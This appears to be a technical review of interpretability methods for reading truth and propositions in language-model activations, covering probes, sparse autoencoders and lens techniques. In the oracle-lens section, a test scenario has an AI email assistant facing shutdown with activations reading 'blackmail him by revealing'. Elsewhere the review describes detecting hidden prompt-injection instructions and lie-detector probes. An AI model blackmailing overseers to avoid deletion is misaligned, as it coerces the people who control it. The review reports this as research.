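France, Rome: (Paris − France) + (Italy − Rome)

The model uses separate dimensions for predicted and input tokens, so the two "Paris" terms cancel, as do the two "France" terms. With "Rome", four terms remain at right angles to one another, and their sum has a squared length of 4.

The next step, layer normalization, rescales the vector to a fixed length. After a false statement, the leftover terms take up part of that length, so everything else in the vector ends up smaller than it would after a true one. A linear probe can detect this difference, and the model's next prediction is more confident after a true statement. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that, without normalization, no linear probe could separate true statements from false ones at the attribute's position in this model.

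Within a few training steps, the model memorized which attribute belonged to which subject. It then learned, more slowly, to separate true from false sequences, which improved its predictions further. With fixed attention weights, the separation appeared even when every training sequence was true, so it doesn't require false statements to cluster in the training data. But when the researchers also trained the attention weights on true sequences alone, the model learned to attend only to the current token and could no longer make the comparison.

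This shows that prediction alone can produce a truth direction, at least in a very simple model. But "true" here only means that a subject appears with its usual attribute, and none of the sequences contains "not". The mechanism could explain how a model detects that Paris goes with France, but it does not explain how a model reverses that result for "Paris is not in France", as the general truth direction requires.

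### Truth, likelihood and association

A signal that compares the expected word with the actual one could simply measure how likely the text is. Critics of truth probes raise this possibility, and also suggest that the probes might detect whether a statement coheres with what the model has learned or whether two words often occur together. In plain statements, all three properties usually correlate with truth. For example, the correlation between truth and the probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigned to a statement was 0.85 for statements about cities and 0.95 for statements about Spanish words.

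Negation is the best control for likelihood and word association. Marks and Tegmark found that the correlation between a statement's probability and its truth fell to −0.63 for negated statements about cities and −0.89 for negated statements about Spanish words. For example, the most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in" is "France", which makes the statement false. A direction that correctly separates true from false statements, both plain and negated, therefore can't be tracking only probability or only the association between Paris and France. Probes trained on likely and unlikely text also did worse than chance where probability and truth were negatively correlated.

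The intervention results are less convincing because moving activations along the likelihood direction also changed the models' judgements of Spanish statements, by 0.70 and 0.54 in the 13B model. Truth and likelihood almost coincide in those statements, so the experiment could not fully separate their effects.

Simple negated sentences also don't rule out confusions that arise in conversation. von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested eight earlier probes for truth, lies or deception on three sets of examples in which a rival property was opposed to truth:

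- **Likelihood.** The prompt contains wrong answers and a scoring rule that rewards them, so the model expects another wrong answer.
- **A character's belief.** The prompt describes someone who privately believes, for example, that 7 × 6 = 13.
- **Compliance.** The wrong answer follows an instruction to use square brackets, and the right answer breaks it.

Every earlier probe failed at least one of the three tests. The researchers then trained a simple linear probe on elementary facts, including answers that conflicted with instructions, and it passed all three. The earlier failures therefore came at least partly from the training examples and do not show that the models lacked a truth signal. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) makes the general point that a probe cannot distinguish truth from the answer the prompt prescribes if the two always match in its training examples. Testing the probe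 on similar examples will not reveal this problem, even if its accuracy is high, because the test must include examples where the two differ.

*LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) reworded statements to look less and less like training text while keeping their meaning. It concludes that the separation between true and false statements relies on superficial resemblance to that text. If so, the signal does not fully pass the rewording test for representing a proposition.

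The hardest alternative to rule out is that models mark whether a statement fits what they have learned, rather than whether it is true. For well-known facts, the true statement is also the one that most of the training text supports. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that the statements in their datasets cannot distinguish truth from properties such as being commonly believed.

In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-32B on documents that gave different accounts of why people use AI assistants. They then compared how the copies represented these claims along a truth direction, which they had already fitted on plain and negated statements about other subjects. Each copy represented its own documents' claims as truer than the competing ones, and the effect held when the researchers negated the claims. Familiarity with the words alone would not produce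 this result. But the fine-tuning presumably also made the claims more probable as text, and their negations less probable, so the experiment does not separate representing a claim as true from representing it as likely text.

### Representing a claim and endorsing it

To mark "The Earth is flat" as false, a model must represent enough of the claim to evaluate it. It can also output the claim while the truth signal stays low. Researchers can study this through role-play, because a model playing a character from the past will produce statements that it contradicts as an assistant.

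In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B play 15 historical characters, including Darwin. They scored false claims that each character would have accepted, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves". On their scale, 0 is the average for ordinary false statements and 1 is the average for true ones. They also had the model assert a claim, then challenged it or asked a question whose answer depended on the claim.

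The table compares three kinds of training. Persona examples are answers written in character. Character training adds a written description of the character's outlook and the model's own reflections in that role. Emergent misalignment occurs when training on narrow harmful material, such as bad medical advice, makes a model behave badly in general. In that row, the truth scores come from claims that deny or endorse historical atrocities, while the other two columns cover a wider range of false claims.

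| Training | Rise in truth score | Defended when challenged | Used in later reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona examples | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Character training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

After training on persona examples, the model identified itself as the character 98% of the time, but it usually abandoned the character's false beliefs when challenged. Prompting the model to play a character also changed what it said but had little effect on the truth signal. The direction that separated claims the character would accept from those it would reject was nearly perpendicular to the truth direction. So the model can represent whether a character such as Darwin would endorse a claim separately from whether the claim is true.

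However, the scores may also reflect plausibility. The characters' false beliefs averaged 0.43 after training on persona examples, nearly halfway from false to true. The training had raised them by only 0.05, so they must have scored well above ordinary falsehoods from the start, perhaps because they sound plausible or because older texts assert them. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may track coherence or likelihood.

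The researchers also applied their probes to statements they had placed in the user's message. Von Klinski and colleagues instead used 8,916 answers that three models had written, either as the normal assistant or as characters such as a flat-earther. Many earlier probes failed to identify the characters' false answers, especially when the true and false answers followed the same character prompt.

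In these cases, the model's usual view conflicts with the character's, so the researchers had to decide which one a lie detector should follow. They chose the answers the model consistently gives as the default assistant when it has no incentive to lie. By that definition, a false answer given in character is a lie even if the character believes it. They chose this definition for safety, because a false answer can mislead a user regardless of why the model gave it.

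## Finding features that last longer than one token

Unlike probes, sparse autoencoders (SAEs) need no labels. An SAE is a small network, separate from the language model. It learns a long list of directions, called features, and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them. Researchers work out what a feature means by reading the texts in which it is most active.

Many features respond only to single words or points of grammar. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a feature for "The" at the start of sentences. A proposition takes at least a clause to express, so such features are of little use for finding one. Several groups have therefore modified SAEs to favour features that last longer.

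### One token at a time

If x(t) is the activation at token t, the SAE computes a strength f(j, t) for every feature j, which is zero for most features and never negative. It then reconstructs the activation as

x̂(t) = b + Σ f(j, t) d(j)

where d(j) is the direction of feature j and b is a fixed vector. In the standard design, training minimizes

loss = Σ over t of [ |x(t) − x̂(t)|² + c Σ f(j, t) ]

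The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which increases the loss when any feature is active and is weighted by c. Many newer SAEs have no penalty and instead limit the number of active features, for example to an average of 20 per token out of 16,384.

The loss is a sum of separate terms, one for each token, so shuffling the activations would not change it. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, show that minimizing it amounts to assuming that

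P(f(1), …, f(T)) = P(f(1)) × … × P(f(T))

where f(t) is the full list of feature strengths at token t. On this assumption, the features at one token reveal nothing about those at the next. Real text is different, since a passage that is in English at one token is almost certainly in English at the next. In the two models that Lubana and colleagues examined, up to 100 preceding activations together explained as much as 80% of the variance in the current one.

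An SAE can still find features that depend on context, because attention has already brought content from earlier tokens into x(t). But the loss does not reward keeping a feature active from one token to the next, and the sparsity penalty discourages it.

### The price of staying active

Suppose 100 tokens describe a trial. A feature for "trial" applies equally to all of them, so it adds to the SAE's sparsity penalty 100 times, while a feature for the word "jury" adds to the penalty only where that word appears. Training therefore favours short-lived features, even though the features people find most meaningful usually apply to whole stretches of text.

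The penalty can also make a long-lived feature look short-lived. Activating the "trial" feature at a token lowers the SAE's training loss only if it reduces the reconstruction error by more than it increases the penalty. Where the two amounts are nearly equal, the feature may switch on and off throughout the passage. The label "legal trials" would then describe the passage correctly but wouldn't explain why the feature is active at one word and not the next.

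One proposed remedy is an SAE that attends to earlier tokens and records only what has changed. In a text that switches from English to Cantonese, a feature for English would be active once, at the start, and a feature for Cantonese would be active at the switch. However, an SAE with its own attention might perform calculations as hard to interpret as the model's.

Attention lets the model combine information from several positions, so a vector can be ambiguous alone but clear in context, as binding labels are. This weakens one defense of the standard design, that a single position is the right unit because the model's MLPs read one position at a time.

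Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, found traces of long-lived content even in standard SAEs. After a feature became active, activations at later tokens stayed partly aligned with its direction. This alignment faded much more slowly in real documents than in a mixture of sentences from different documents, and the rate varied widely between features. Adding the previous token's features to the reconstruction removed 0.4–0.9% of the remaining error, while adding features from unrelated text did not help. A standard SAE therefore loses little reconstruction accuracy by ignoring this persistence.

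### Rewarding similarity between neighbouring tokens

Bhalla and colleagues' Temporal SAE reserves 20% of its features for high-level content, such as the subject of a passage, and leaves 80% for low-level detail. The high-level features must reconstruct the activation as well as they can by themselves, and the low-level ones fill in what is missing. A further term in the loss, called a contrastive loss, applies only to the high-level features. If z(i, t) is the list of those features at token t of text i, and s is cosine similarity, the main part of this term is

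−(1/N) Σ log [ exp s(z(i, t), z(i, t − 1)) / Σ exp s(z(i, t), z(k, t − 1)) ]

The outer sum covers the N texts in a training batch, and the inner sum compares text i with every text k in the batch. The loss is low when the high-level features at a token resemble those at the previous token of the same text more than those in other texts. Without the comparison to other texts, the SAE could lower the loss by keeping the same features active everywhere.

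The researchers trained Temporal SAEs on Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B, then trained probes on the features to identify the subject of an exam question, which question a token came from and the token's part of speech. The Temporal SAE did better than two standard designs on the first two tasks and about as well on the third. Replacing the contrastive loss with a simple penalty on differences between neighbouring tokens reduced accuracy by 7 percentage points on the first task and 10 on the second.

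The Temporal SAE explained nearly as much of the variance in activations as the best standard SAE, with 75% against 76% in Gemma and 94% against 95% in Pythia. A variant that compared each token with a random earlier one, instead of its neighbour, was 11 points better at identifying questions but 10 points worse at identifying parts of speech. Features that last longer may therefore capture less local detail.

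The split between high and low levels may also be less reliable than it seems. Bhalla and colleagues measured how sharply features jump between tokens, with lower scores meaning smoother features. In Pythia, their high-level features scored 0.09 and their low-level features 0.17. Luo and colleagues trained their own Temporal SAE on a version of the same model and found the reverse order, with high-level features at 0.18 and low-level features at 0.11.

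### Separating the expected from the new

Lubana and colleagues' method, Temporal Feature Analysis, comes closer to the idea of recording only changes. It divides each activation into two parts at right angles to each other:

x(t) = predictable part + new part

An attention layer computes the predictable part of the current activation from earlier activations, and a standard SAE encodes the remainder. The sparsity penalty applies only to the remainder, so a topic that continues for 100 tokens can stay in the predictable part without adding to the penalty again.

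In Gemma 2 2B, the method reconstructed activations about as well as standard SAEs. The predictable part made up 74–81% of the reconstruction's length but explained 11–17% of its variance, while the new part explained about 65%. One would expect this if the predictable part is large but changes slowly.

To see what the predictable part contains, the researchers generated 50 stories with clear boundaries between events. The predictable part's codes were much more similar for two tokens from the same event than for two tokens from different events. With the new part's codes or those from standard SAEs, two tokens had little similarity whether or not they came from the same event.

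Another test used sentences such as "The old man the boat", in which "man" is a verb but readers first take it for a noun. Grouping the words by the similarity of their predictable codes gave the correct grammatical structure, while standard SAE codes suggested the misleading one. In 50 such sentences, the predictable codes for the subject and verb were about as similar as in unambiguous versions such as "The sailors man the boat". Grammatical structure is closer to a claim than a topic is. But a code that changes slowly will be similar at neighbouring words in almost any sentence, so the stable similarity scores are weak evidence that it records the grammar.

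The researchers also tried changing the model's predictions. They gave Gemma long strings of words produced by a random walk around a network of nine words, and the model learned from these strings which words could follow which. When the researchers replaced the last token's position in this network with another word's position, the predictions changed as expected for four of the nine words. None of the other codes allowed such edits.

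The method has two drawbacks. Luo and colleagues count about a billion parameters in its attention layer for a dictionary of 16,384 features. The predictable part is also dense, meaning that many features are active at once. The readable feature descriptions that Lubana and colleagues present come from the new part, which doesn't last.

### Learning how long each feature lasts

Luo and colleagues' Persistent SAE doesn't decide in advance which features should last. It keeps a running state for every feature:

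h(j, t) = λ(j) h(j, t − 1) + (1 − λ(j)) a(j, t)

Here a(j, t) is the feature's new activation at token t, and the SAE reconstructs the model's activation from the states h. Training sets λ(j), the feature's persistence, between 0 and 0.999. If λ(j) is 0.1, a tenth of the state remains at the next token. If it is 0.9, 59% remains after five tokens and 12% after 20. The limit on active features applies only to new activations, so a feature can remain in the state without counting toward the limit again. About 22 new activations per token were enough to keep 400–500 features in the state.

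Most features were fast. The fastest half mainly detected strings such as "all of", while the slowest 1% responded to subjects such as cosmology or ethnic conflict. Slow features were active more often than expected at punctuation and conjunctions, which fits the evidence for summary positions. Reconstruction was about as accurate as with standard SAEs, but slow features were harder to describe. In Gemma 2 2B, an automatic score of how well descriptions predict feature activity was 0.79 for slow features and 0.89 for fast ones.

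The paper describes five of Gemma's slow features, with λ between 0.77 and 0.92. Without new activations, their states would halve within about three to eight tokens, which is shorter than many sentences. Some smoothness in the slow features comes from the formula, because averaging over time makes any signal smoother. The new activations of slow features were less smooth than the activations of standard SAEs.

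A security test gives the strongest evidence that the slow features track something in the model. Gemma read records of an AI agent's work, some of which contained a malicious instruction hidden in an email or web page. Among probes trained at the end of the suspicious text, those using fast features or standard SAEs detected the instruction best. Up to 350 tokens later, those probes had fallen towards chance, while slow features retained a clearer signal.

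Luo and colleagues attribute this to both the stored state and repeated activation of the same features. For features like the five described, nearly all of it must come from repeated activation, because less than a trillionth of the original state would remain after 350 tokens. The information must therefore have kept coming from the language model itself. Adding a direction built from slow features also made Gemma more likely to answer that an attack had occurred.

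### Averaging over a passage

A simpler approach is to average a passage's activations and train the SAE on the averages. Details that vary from token to token tend to cancel out, while anything common to the whole passage remains.

Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, used averaging to find features of whole turns in conversations with Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. An AI judge compared lists of features with a summary of each turn's content, form and tone. It preferred the turn-averaged list, which gave a fuller general description, in 87.9% of comparisons with other lists. But averaging loses the specifics that distinguish one text from another. When the judge had to pick out the original text from ten candidates, it succeeded 73.9% of the time with turn-averaged features and 95.0% with the best list from a standard SAE.

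One example seems to involve the truth of a claim. The text falsely stated that 95 is the highest number below 100 without the digit 9. The turn-averaged SAE activated a feature for incorrect answers to puzzles of this kind, while the standard SAE found only features for digits and numerical reasoning. However, the researchers chose this example by hand, and the feature might respond to any answer to such a puzzle. A better test would check whether the feature stays inactive when the text gives the correct answer, 88.

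In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) averaged Qwen3.5-9B's activations over passages of 32 to 512 tokens. One of their SAEs, Mean-Chunk, reconstructs a passage's average. Another, Cross-Chunk, predicts the average of a neighbouring passage, which the model has processed separately. In a random sample of features, 34.8% of Mean-Chunk's had a consistent meaning that a fixed phrase or punctuation pattern could not explain, compared with 17.2% for a standard SAE.

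Cross-Chunk was best at matching passages from the same document when they shared few words. It ranked the right passage in its top five 77.0% of the time, compared with 64.1% for a Temporal SAE. But neighbouring passages usually share a subject and rarely repeat the same claim, so training an SAE to predict one from the other favours features that represent the subject over features that represent the claims.

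### Where a feature is active and what it is about

All these methods look for features that are active over many tokens, or that describe their average. A feature can also be *about* many tokens while being active at only one. A mathematical theory called condensation makes this distinction by giving every concept a scope, the set of tokens it is about.

Suppose a coin toss decides whether a three-word text is about animals or tools. Each word is "cat" or "dog" if the topic is animals, and "hammer" or "saw" if it is tools, with equal chances. The text contains four bits of information, one for the topic and one for each word choice. The topic has a scope of three tokens, and each word choice has a scope of one.

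Answering a question about some of the tokens requires reading every concept whose scope includes any of them. The concepts covering a token must also be enough to reconstruct it. The table gives the number of bits one must read under three ways of storing the same information.

| Tokens asked about | Bits needed | Each word stored whole | Topic stored for all three tokens | Topic stored for tokens 2 and 3 only |
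|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 and 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 and 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| All three | 4 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

Only the correct scope avoids reading the topic twice. In the last column, the first word needs its own copy of the topic, so any question about that word and another one requires an extra bit.

SAEs don't identify a feature's scope, meaning the tokens it covers. An activation can depend on every token up to its position, so tracing what a feature depends on would give every feature at that position the same scope. An informal experiment with a small transformer and GPT-2 small instead assigned scopes by checking which tokens each feature correlated with. On the first eight words of children's stories, SAE features saved the most bits, followed by principal components (the directions along which activations vary most) and then random directions. The best SAE feature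 detected "once upon a time there was a", so its scope was all eight words.

The SAE was outperformed on a task in which the model had to remember which of 50 words came first. It used a separate feature for each word, such as "the first word is gym", where a few broader features would have stored more information. On random extracts from the web, no method did noticeably better than storing each token separately, probably because the fifth token of a random extract has no particular role. The number of possible scopes also doubles with each extra token, from 255 for eight tokens to over a million for 20, so checking them all soon becomes impractical.

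### Topic or claim

Because a model's representation at each token can draw only on that token and earlier ones, a feature for the claim "Greg is a nurse" might be active only at "nurse" or the full stop, even though the claim spans the whole sentence. A method that looks for features active throughout the sentence would tend to miss it and find a feature for the topic of jobs instead.

None of the studies of temporal, persistent or averaged features compares a sentence with its negation or with a version that swaps the roles. Bhalla and colleagues probed for subjects, questions and parts of speech, and Luo and colleagues probed for subjects and hidden instructions. A feature for jobs, or for a formal tone, could pass every test except the one for hidden instructions without distinguishing "Greg is a nurse and Laura is a physicist" from "Laura is a nurse and Greg is a physicist".

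Wang and colleagues separated content from wording by looking for features that detect backtracking, where a passage describes abandoning one plan for another, and then removing giveaway words such as "wait". Mean-Chunk still detected 66% of the passages, compared with under 5% for the standard and Temporal SAEs. SAE features can respond to particular words rather than to content. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) describes an apparent reasoning feature that responded to words such as "eggs" and "tax" in any context. But a backtracking feature detects that a plan changed, not which plan it was.

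The closest work to finding features for who did what uses SAEs trained at a single token. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* uses the full stop after sentences such as "The actor will see the chef" and scores how well features match pairs of a word and a role, such as "actor" as subject. In three language models, a sum of three such pairs explained over 60% of the variation in the full stop's activation. The words alone, whatever their roles, must explain some of that variation. Every sentence also had the same form, so "subject" could mean "first noun".

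*From Correlation to Cause* (2026) found features that were much more active when a name was the indirect object (the recipient in a sentence about giving) than when it was the subject. It warns against naming features from such correlations alone. The activations came from the end of the prompt, where the model had to supply the recipient's name, so a feature that seems to represent "Mary is the recipient" might only represent "the next word is Mary".

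Even reliable features for words and roles would need combining, and features don't simply add up. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, found that adding compatible adjectives to a noun switched off some of the noun's features, even though people would say the object was still the same kind of thing, as a "yellow shovel" is still a shovel.

*PolySAE* (2026) represents combinations of features by adding terms to the reconstruction that depend on two or three features being active together. One such term joins a feature for "Black" with one for "Americans". Of the 70,000 pairs evaluated, 12% closely matched the concept that the two features would suggest together. But multiplying two features gives the same result in either order, so a product of "Ann" and "Ben" can't show who loves whom unless the features already record the roles.

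## Translating activations into words and phrases

The logit lens applies a language model's final steps to an intermediate activation, producing a ranked list of the tokens the model would predict if it stopped at that layer. In earlier layers the list is mostly meaningless, because the activations there are not yet in the form that the final steps normally receive.

Several newer lenses correct for this. Like the logit lens, they produce words directly, so their output doesn't need labels, unlike the features of a sparse autoencoder. Some can also decode phrases, which come closer than single words to expressing a proposition.

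### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. It estimates which tokens an activation makes the model more likely to write, either immediately or later in the text. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, built it as follows:

1. They ran the model on 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each, similar to its training data.
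2. At each position, they computed how a tiny change in the activation at layer l would change the last layer's activations at that position and all later ones. These effects form a matrix called a Jacobian.
3. They averaged the matrices over all positions and texts to get a single matrix for each layer.

If h(t, l) is the activation at token t and layer l, the matrix is

J(l) = average of ∂h(t′, last) / ∂h(t, l), for all t′ ≥ t

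To read an activation h from layer l, the lens computes

scores = softmax(U norm(J(l) h))

where norm is the model's final normalization and U is the matrix that turns a final activation into a score for every token. Without J(l), this would be the logit lens.

An activation may affect whether the model says a word for reasons specific to one text. Averaging this effect over many texts leaves a general tendency to say the word. This gives each token in the vocabulary a fixed direction at each layer, and the lens ranks the tokens by how far the activation points along their directions.

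In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the readouts were mostly noise in the first third of the layers and showed the next token in the last few. In between, they often contained words for concepts that appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. On a prompt that required the model to work out "Mars" before answering "red", the top token changed from "color" to "Mars" to "red" through the layers. The logit lens also produced "Mars" and "red", but in earlier layers it gave fragments such as "vah".

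To test whether the model uses these directions, Gurnee and colleagues measured how far an activation pointed along the directions for two concepts and swapped the two amounts. When they swapped countries, the model gave the answer for the new country in 42 of 48 cases. The same swap never worked for questions about relations between numbers, although doubling its strength often produced the expected answer where the original swap had failed.

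A concept can be missing from the readout even though the activation contains it. For example, past-tense sentences strongly activated a probe for tense, but "past" stayed far down the lens's list. The readout also doesn't show the model's attitude to a concept. When the researchers told the model to imagine that some JavaScript code was written in Python, "python" rose in the list, but the output of a probe for Python code hardly changed. Someone who saw only the word "python" could not tell whether the model took the code to be Python or was just imagining it.

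### What the average measures

Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, give a mathematical reason for averaging. Let y be the average of the last layer's activations from the current position onwards. The matrix that best predicts y from the current activation h, in the sense of least squared error, is

W = Cov(y, h) Cov(h)⁻¹

where Cov is the covariance. If the activations follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, the average Jacobian equals W exactly. The J-lens would then be the best linear prediction of the model's future final activations.

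Real activations are not Gaussian, and a linear map cannot fully reproduce what the later layers compute. In Qwen3-8B, the errors from both sources were largest in the early layers, which would explain why the lens produces noise there.

The average also hides large differences between positions. Yan and colleagues measured how strongly each position affected each later one and found that a small share of the pairs accounted for most of the total effect. Many of the strong effects were on the same position or nearby ones. Others involved a few positions that influenced many later tokens or received information from many earlier ones. A lens built from only the 10–20% of positions with the strongest effects better recovered intermediate concepts. The J-lens therefore mostly reflects what the model might output soon, together with the influence of a few important positions.

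### Outside assessments

Anthropic asked an outside interpretability researcher to write a public review of the work. The reviewer was convinced that the model stores intermediate results along directions that many parts of the network can use, but considered the J-lens only a rough way of reading them. The reviewer expected it to miss some concepts and report others that were not there, and judged it more useful for forming hypotheses about what a model is doing than for confirming them.

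The reviewer considered the swaps among the strongest evidence, but they may have a simpler explanation. If the vector for "Paris" is roughly the vector for "France" plus a general direction for capitals, inserting "France" inserts much of the answer. Swapping the capitals directly should then work about as well as swapping the countries. In Anthropic's results, swapping the intermediate concept worked much better than swapping the answer in the middle layers, which counts against this explanation. But in the reviewer's experiments with Qwen3.6-27B, the two swaps worked about equally well on some prompts.

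The reviewer and two colleagues reproduced several of the original findings in that model, using a lens built from only 25 texts. Qwen's vocabulary includes Chinese tokens that each express a phrase, such as "what does it mean" or "this sentence". These tokens appeared in the readout after ambiguous lines, often at line breaks. When the researchers weakened the corresponding directions, the model became worse at identifying the kind of text it was reading. The results are preliminary, but they suggest that models represent ideas that take several words in English and that the J-lens finds them only if the vocabulary has a token for them.

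In an independent test on GPT-2, the logit lens was better than the J-lens at identifying the model's own next token at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. It was also better at predicting each of the five tokens after that position. Building the J-lens from 150 texts instead of 30 made little difference.

The next-token result is consistent with the original study, in which Gurnee and colleagues found that the J-lens was the worst of three lenses at matching a model's next-token predictions. They consider this desirable, because the directions that best predict the output differ from those that best reveal the steps leading to it. The GPT-2 test did not cover intermediate steps.

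The result for later tokens is harder to explain, since the J-lens is supposed to capture effects on them. One possible reason is that the lens measures which words an activation makes more likely on average, rather than which words come next in a particular text. GPT-2 is also very small, and the logit lens works unusually well on it. Gurnee and colleagues say they do not know whether small models have the structure they found in large ones.

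### Why a phrase needs its own vector

The J-lens has one direction per token, so it can only identify concepts that fit in a single token. "Photosynthesis" appears as "phot" at best, and "blackmail" as "black", which could equally be the start of "black hole" or "black coffee". "Prompt injection" appears as two separate entries that the reader has to combine.

The J-lens calculation doesn't extend easily to words with several tokens. The probability of writing "photosynthesis" depends on all its tokens, but the model predicts the later ones only after it has written "phot". An experimenter would have to generate the first tokens before measuring an activation's effect on the rest.

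Averaging the directions of separate words loses their order, as it does in older sentence vectors, so "black hole" and "hole black" get the same vector. Gurnee and colleagues tried averaging the J-lens scores of a word's tokens, but this did not make longer words easier to find.

### The template lens

Gurnee and colleagues' first extension, the template lens, learns a direction for a whole word from texts in which the word is about to appear. They applied it to about 12,700 common words:

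1. For each word, Claude wrote short passages that ended just before the word would naturally come next. The passages varied in topic and style and never used the word itself.
2. The researchers ran the model being studied on the passages and averaged its activations at the last position.
3. They centred this average by subtracting the average for the other words, which removed whatever the passages had in common.
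4. They whitened the result, which reduces the weight of directions along which activations vary a lot whatever the next word is.

If μ(w) is the average activation before word w, μ is the overall average and Σ is the covariance of the activations, the template is

t(w) = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (μ(w) − μ)

The term λI is a small correction that keeps the calculation stable. As an example of whitening, suppose activations have two independent dimensions with variances of 100 and 1, and the average for "photosynthesis" differs from the overall average by 5 in both. Without the correction, the template is (0.05, 5). It points almost entirely along the second dimension, where a difference of 5 is unusual.

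The theorem that links the average Jacobian to linear prediction also gives a reason to expect templates to resemble J-lens directions. If g(x) is the probability that the model writes w next when its activation is x, and the activations are Gaussian, then

average of ∇g(x) = Σ⁻¹ × average of g(x)(x − μ)

The left side is the average effect of the activation on the probability of the word, which is roughly what the J-lens measures. The right side is roughly the template. In practice the J-lens and the template match less closely, because activations are not Gaussian and the probability of a word depends on more than one activation.

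The researchers tested the J-lens and the template lens on 126 prompts that required the model to work out an unstated concept of one to four tokens. The J-lens often placed single-token concepts in its top ten, but its success fell sharply as the concepts got longer. The template lens performed about equally well at every length. In 112 tests that swapped one concept for another, only the J-lens did worse on longer concepts.

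One of the swaps used a question about the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* and *The Nutcracker*. The model answered "Russian" without the swap, and "German" when the researchers exchanged the templates for Tchaikovsky and Beethoven in the middle layers. The reverse swap worked on a question about Beethoven. Neither swap worked with the J-lens directions for "tch" and "beeth". The template therefore captures something about the composer that the model uses in its answer and that the first token's direction lacks.

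The method has several weaknesses:

- In early layers, it sometimes shows the final answer instead of the intermediate concept.
- In the last layer, the word the model was about to write appeared in the top ten only 67% of the time, even when the lens had a template for it.
- A few words ranked highly in many texts where they were irrelevant, and the researchers simply removed them from the vocabulary.
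- Someone has to choose the vocabulary in advance, and each word requires a few hundred runs of the model.

A template may also pick up more than the word itself. Passages that lead up to "photosynthesis" usually mention plants or sunlight, however much their style varies, so a high score might mean only that the model is processing something about plants.

### The oracle lens

Nobody could list every possible phrase in advance, so Gurnee and colleagues also built the oracle lens, which generates candidate phrases itself. It requires two additional models, a reconstructor and an oracle that proposes the phrases. They tested it on Claude Haiku 4.5.

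The researchers first trained the reconstructor to turn phrases from Claude's responses into template vectors. They then froze it and used reinforcement learning to train the oracle. Given an activation, the oracle proposes a set of phrases, and it earns more reward the better their vectors add up to the activation. If p(1), …, p(K) are the phrases and r(p) is the reconstructor's vector for phrase p, the approximation is

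x ≈ c(1) r(p(1)) + … + c(K) r(p(K))

where x is the whitened activation and no weight c(k) can be negative. In most of the published examples, the oracle proposed ten phrases of four tokens each.

Freezing the reconstructor limits confabulation because the oracle has to use phrases whose vectors are already fixed. Natural-language autoencoders also translate activations into text and back, but their two models learn together, so the reconstructor can adapt to false descriptions of the activation.

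On average, the phrases explained 31% of the variance in the whitened activations. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the oracle lens may extract only content that the model is ready to put into words. Poor template vectors or the limit on the number of phrases could also account for some of the unexplained 69%.

The oracle's phrases can be much more specific than the J-lens's tokens. In one test scenario, Claude works as a company's email assistant and learns that the executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. At an unremarkable word in an email's sign-off, the J-lens showed "black", while the oracle's phrases included "blackmail him by revealing" and "personal leverage over him". On a program with a bug, the oracle produced "delete keys while iterating", which identifies the mistake.

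At most tokens, the phrases looked like upcoming text. For example, after "for k" in a program, the oracle produced the rest of the line of code. At full stops, line breaks and other delimiters, the phrases were often comments on the situation. At the timestamp of an email announcing that the AI system would be wiped, one phrase was "This would be equivalent to my own deletion". When the researchers let the model continue from that point, it wrote only ordinary text such as "2 hours ago".

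The researchers did not train the oracle to treat delimiters differently, so they attribute the contrast to the activations themselves. This fits the evidence that some models gather content at summary positions, and suggests that they also store judgements about the text there. However, the researchers give only selected examples and do not count how often delimiters produce commentary. A phrase's vector also represents what the model might be about to write, so a good match for "my own deletion" shows only that the activation resembles those that come before such a remark. It does not show that the model believes the remark.

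### Concept Lens

Both extensions take considerable preparation. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* estimates that an oracle lens for a single layer of Qwen3.6-27B needs 2,000–4,000 hours on an A100, a powerful graphics processor. A template lens needs 20–30 hours and up to $2,000 to generate the passages. The paper's own method, Concept Lens, takes about 0.1 hours to prepare once a J-lens exists, because it does most of its work only when someone wants to read an activation. That work has two stages.

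The method takes tokens from the J-lens's ranking as possible first tokens of the concept. It gives the model the original prompt and one of these tokens, such as "black", and has the model complete the concept. The most likely completions become the candidates.

**Score.** The method puts each candidate into a fixed text that asks the model to remember the concept and then states that the capital of France is Paris. While the model reads the statement about Paris, its activations still carry traces of the concept. The candidate's vector is a weighted average of these activations, after subtracting what is normally present at each position:

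v(C) = Σ α(t) [h(t, C) − μ(t)]

Here h(t, C) is the activation at token t after the model has read candidate C, μ(t) is the usual activation at that token, and α(t) is a weight. The method uses the J-lens to map the vector to the layer being read and measures how closely its direction matches that of the original activation. It then ranks the candidates alongside all the single tokens.

Since the model processes the candidate's words in order, "black hole" and "hole black" can get different vectors. The score doesn't depend on how likely the model was to propose the candidate, so a phrase can't rank first just because it is common.

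To check the vectors, the researchers took 500 words that are single tokens in all five of their models and split each into two, such as "air" and "port" for "airport". They used the J-lens direction for the whole word as the correct answer. In 98.0–99.8% of cases, the vector built from the split word was closer to that direction than to the direction for any of the other 499 words. Averaging the two fragments' directions succeeded in only 23–67% of cases.

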